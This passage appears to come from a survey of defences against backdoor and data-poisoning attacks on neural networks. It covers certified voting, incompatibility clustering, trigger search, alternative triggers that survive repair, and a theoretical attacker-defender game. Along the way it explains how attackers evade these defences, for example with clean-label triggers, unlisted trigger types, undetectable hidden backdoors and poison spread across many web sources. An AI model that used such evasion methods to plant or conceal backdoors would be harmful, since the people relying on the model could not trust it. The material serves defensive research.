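Later methods improve the guarantee by using information that a simple vote count leaves out. Suppose 22 networks vote for "frog", 14 for "airplane" and 14 for various other classes, so "frog" leads by 8. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round, in which every network votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher. If 10 of the 14 networks that voted for other classes now choose "frog", the lead grows to 14.

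The second round also gives the attacker new options, such as eliminating "frog" in the first round, so the guarantee has to cover whichever option needs the least poisoning. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still up to 4.7 percentage points higher than with the best earlier method. In some cases, a version that used about 32 times less training also beat that method.

The standard formula also makes the worst-case assumption that a single changed example always flips a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker must change to flip each network's vote. If every network in the first frog example needed three changed labels, an attacker would have to change 30 to flip ten votes, and the guarantee would cover 29 changed labels instead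 of nine.

On CIFAR-10, their calculation with the training data split into 10 parts guaranteed the median test image's prediction against up to 26.5% more changed labels than the standard calculation did with 1,000 parts. A defender might therefore not need to split the data so finely. However, the main results assume infinitely wide networks and attackers who change only labels, so they don't cover an attacker who pastes a trigger onto images.

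Sparse data make the trade-off worse. On small graph datasets, where an attacker may change both labels and connections, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) could use only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were then safe against even one change.

Certified accuracy, as Levine and Feizi define it, is also a pessimistic measure of robustness to backdoors, because it is calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image. A real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends voting to generated text, includes a joint guarantee for many test inputs under a single poisoning budget.

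### Data that do not help each other

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) gives up certified guarantees and returns to identifying the poisoned data. Jin, Sun and Rinard note that the best certified method they knew of protected only 16% of CIFAR-10 test images against 50 poisoned training images. They assume instead that training on either clean or poisoned data doesn't improve accuracy on the other.

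To make this precise, let $S$ and $T$ be two sets of examples. Train a network on a random fraction $\alpha$ of $S$ and $T$ combined, and call its average error on $S$ $\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha)$. Without $T$, the error is $\epsilon(S;\alpha)$. The set $T$ is incompatible with $S$ if adding it does not reduce the error:

$$\epsilon(S;\alpha)\le\epsilon(S\mid T;\alpha).$$

Jin and colleagues prove that clean and poisoned data can be separated in principle if every set of poisoned examples is incompatible with every set of clean ones, and vice versa. The defender looks for the group of examples that a network learns best from a random fraction of the same group, and takes the smallest if there are several. This group contains only clean examples or only poisoned ones, because removing one kind from a mixed group would make it smaller without increasing the error. The defender can then take this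 group out and repeat the search on the rest.

Nobody can compare all possible groups, so inverse self-paced learning approximates the search:

1. Start with the whole dataset as the current group.
2. Train the network on a random fraction of the current group.
3. Compute the loss on every example in the dataset, averaged with the losses from earlier rounds.
4. Make the examples with the lowest losses the new current group, a little smaller than the last one, and go back to step 2 until the group reaches a chosen size.

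Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, the procedure selects examples with a low loss. But it can work whether the network learns the poison or the clean data first, as long as each group ends up with only poisoned or only clean examples.

A network trained on each group then votes on which groups are clean. It votes for every group in which it classifies more than half of the examples correctly, and its vote is worth one point for each example in its own group. If there are two clean groups of 5,000 and 4,000 examples and a poisoned group of 1,000, each clean group gets at least 9,000 points, while the poisoned group gets only its own 1,000. The defender keeps the groups with more than half of the possible 10,000 points. This step assumes that most of the data are clean and that a network trained on one clean group correctly classifies most of the examples in the others.

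In tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, the defence reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 cases. It did best when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the source class (50 of 55 cases) and worst at 20% (36 of 55). The hardest triggers were small pictures, such as a peace sign, pasted onto CIFAR-10 images. The defence stopped only 12 of the 24 attacks that used them.

### Why clean labels can break incompatibility

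Jin and colleagues also tested the assumption directly by adding more and more poison to a clean dataset. In a dirty-label attack that labelled aeroplanes as birds, the network got worse at recognising clean aeroplanes, but its accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

The poisoned images in the clean-label attack were aeroplanes that the attacker had altered to resemble other classes but that kept their correct label, "airplane". Accuracy on clean aeroplanes rose, since the network still learned something about aeroplanes from the poisoned images. Accuracy on the other classes fell by enough to lower overall accuracy, probably because the network learned from the altered images to classify pictures of other things as aeroplanes. So the attack satisfied the assumption overall, but only because of the alterations.

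An attacker who adds a trigger to otherwise unaltered images of the target class would get the benefit without the harm. That could explain why inverse self-paced learning did well in most of Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments but failed against their largest clean-label attack that added only the trigger.

Jin and colleagues prove that one attack on a linear classifier satisfies incompatibility, but the result is weak evidence about real images. In their setting, the two clean classes are so far apart that a couple of training examples are enough to classify everything correctly. The error on clean data is then already zero, so more data, poisoned or not, could not reduce it.

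### Searching a finished network for its trigger

Someone who downloads a trained network has no training data to divide or sort, but they can still look for a trigger if they know roughly what to look for. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender knows a few general types of trigger, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warping, and that the trigger works on nearly every image. The defender needs a few clean images and must be able to run the network, but doesn't need access to its parameters.

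To find a patch, the search starts with a random one and repeatedly changes a pixel, the shape or the position. It keeps every change that makes the patch more effective. Early on, it also accepts many changes that make the patch less effective, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one, but it accepts fewer of these over time.

Popovic and colleagues guide this search with a smoothed version of the attack success rate, which changes even when a patch improves only slightly. The unsmoothed rate would be a poor guide, since a slightly better patch may not change the predicted class of any test image. They report almost perfect detection across many attacks and networks.

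An attacker can evade the search by using a type of trigger that isn't on the list, or perhaps by accepting a lower success rate. The search can also find natural triggers, which Popovic and colleagues count as vulnerabilities like any other.

The defender must also guess what the attacker wants. A search for a pattern that moves all images into one class can miss a backdoor that affects only one source class, so Popovic and colleagues adapt the measure of success to each kind of goal. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attack with no trigger to find. The attacker adds images from a class that the network isn't supposed to know and gives them the label of a known class. An access-control system could then learn to treat an unknown kind of intruder as a friend.

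Yang and colleagues' defence looks for an artificial input that the network confidently assigns to a known class even though the input's latent representation doesn't resemble that of any known class. They assume that clean networks have no such inputs. They tested the defence on very large attacks. On CIFAR-10, they relabelled all 5,000 training images of the hidden class and left 45,000 ordinary images.

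### Removing the trigger but not the backdoor

Finding the trigger may not be enough to repair the network. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied networks after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. They found other changes to the images that still produced the attacker's class more than 90% of the time. The experiments covered four attacks, including BadNets and WaNet, and three image datasets.

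To find these alternative triggers, they separately averaged the latent representations of clean images and of the same images with the original trigger. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. For each test image, they then searched for a small change that both raises the score of the target class and moves the representation in that direction.

The success rate alone is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because small changes computed separately for each image can fool most networks, including ones without a backdoor. A standard search that ignores the backdoor direction often found changes that moved representations along it, which is more relevant evidence. Abad and colleagues also offer a proof that alternative triggers must exist, but in part of the paper the "backdoor region" contains every representation that the network assigns to the target class, including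 those of ordinary photographs of that class.

An attacker needs the network's parameters to compute such changes, which makes them harder to use than a sticker. They give defenders a reason to test a repaired network with more than the original trigger. They also give defenders a reason to remove the poison before training where that is possible, since a network that was never trained on it has no backdoor to repair.

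### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can win whatever the attacker does. Their attacker can rewrite the model freely, without having to go through the training data, and the trigger is one complete input instead of a pattern that fits on any image. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions. Each function gives every input a 0 or a 1.
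2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can see the complete function.

The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose the class contains every function that gives 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could choose an original function that gives 1 at $x^*$ and a backdoored function that gives 1 at some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, it would have a single 1 in a random place and come with an unrelated random input, so the defender could only guess whether it was backdoored.

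Under the actual rules, the attacker has to fix $f$ before the trigger is drawn, and $f$ almost certainly gives 0 at the trigger. The backdoored function must then give 1 there, so the defender wins nearly every time by checking whether the function gives 1 on the given input.

An attacker who knows the trigger in advance can, in effect, start with a function that behaves unusually on the trigger, remove that behaviour, and call the result the backdoored function. The example of cats in hats poses much the same problem. Choosing the trigger at random removes this symmetry between the original and backdoored functions, because the original can't have been designed around the trigger.

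### When the defender can win

If computing time is no object, the answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the measure of flexibility that Manoj and Blum also use. The defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. In a more flexible class, the attacker can change the answer at one input without making the function look any stranger than the others.

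The winning strategy learns from small samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, a sample of 200 inputs has at most a 20% chance of containing one on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender labels the sample with the suspect function, then learns from the labelled sample to predict the answer for the given input. The defender repeats this with many new samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function's own output, the input is probably the trigger. This strategy adapts a voting method for poisoned data that follows Levine and Feizi's approach.

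The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn also has a fast defence strategy. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can scramble the function so that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing.

Defence can also be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 20 questions covers about one input in a million. Suppose the backdoor may affect at most one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Then the trigger must take at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the backdoored one. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input takes that many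 questions in it is at most 0.1%. A defender can therefore reject inputs that take unusually many questions.

These results replace the strongest-feature assumption with conditions on the attacker and the model. The trigger must be random, the backdoor must almost never affect ordinary inputs, and the model must come from a class simple enough to learn. Real attackers choose their triggers, and a trigger such as a hat or a company's name also occurs in ordinary data. Neural networks have a very high VC dimension, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be tiny.

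The game gives the defender a specific input to judge because inspecting the model alone can miss a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that an attacker who supplies the model can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. If the proof's cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient search of a finished network for its trigger can work against every attacker.

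### How well researchers test defences

Without such a proof, confidence in a defence depends on its experiments. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading conferences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only around 20% used ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and roughly 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model.

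The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 defences. Incompatibility clustering, Jin and colleagues' method, left the BadNets attack with an average success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift stopped the attacks while keeping useful accuracy. When the reviewers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

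Some of these tests were harsh on the defences. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-100 puts 2,500 poisoned images into a target class with 500 clean ones, and the reviewers also tested a rate of 20%. They used each defence's default settings on every dataset and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. However, a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to it.

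### Recording where data came from

A defender who looks only at the photographs can't tell who put a hat on a cat. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument therefore also supports recording who supplied each photograph, when it entered the dataset and whether anyone has changed it since. If 100 photographs of cats in hats all come from a web domain that changed owners last month, the defender has a reason to suspect them that the pixels couldn't provide. Cryptographic hashes can reveal later changes to a photograph, but not poison that was there from the start.

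Good records would also make it easier to assemble the trusted examples that BaDLoss and similar defences need, and they could strengthen voting. Levine and Feizi's rule assigns each image to a part by its pixels, but a defender could assign it by its source. An attacker who controls one source could then change only one vote, however many images they poison. In the first frog example, the guarantee would cover nine dishonest sources instead of nine added images. The networks would probably be less accurate, because each would learn from fewer kinds of source.

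However, records don't prove intent, and they help only if the attacker can't pose as many different sources. An attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over comment sections on 250 unrelated sites would appear in the records as 250 different suppliers.
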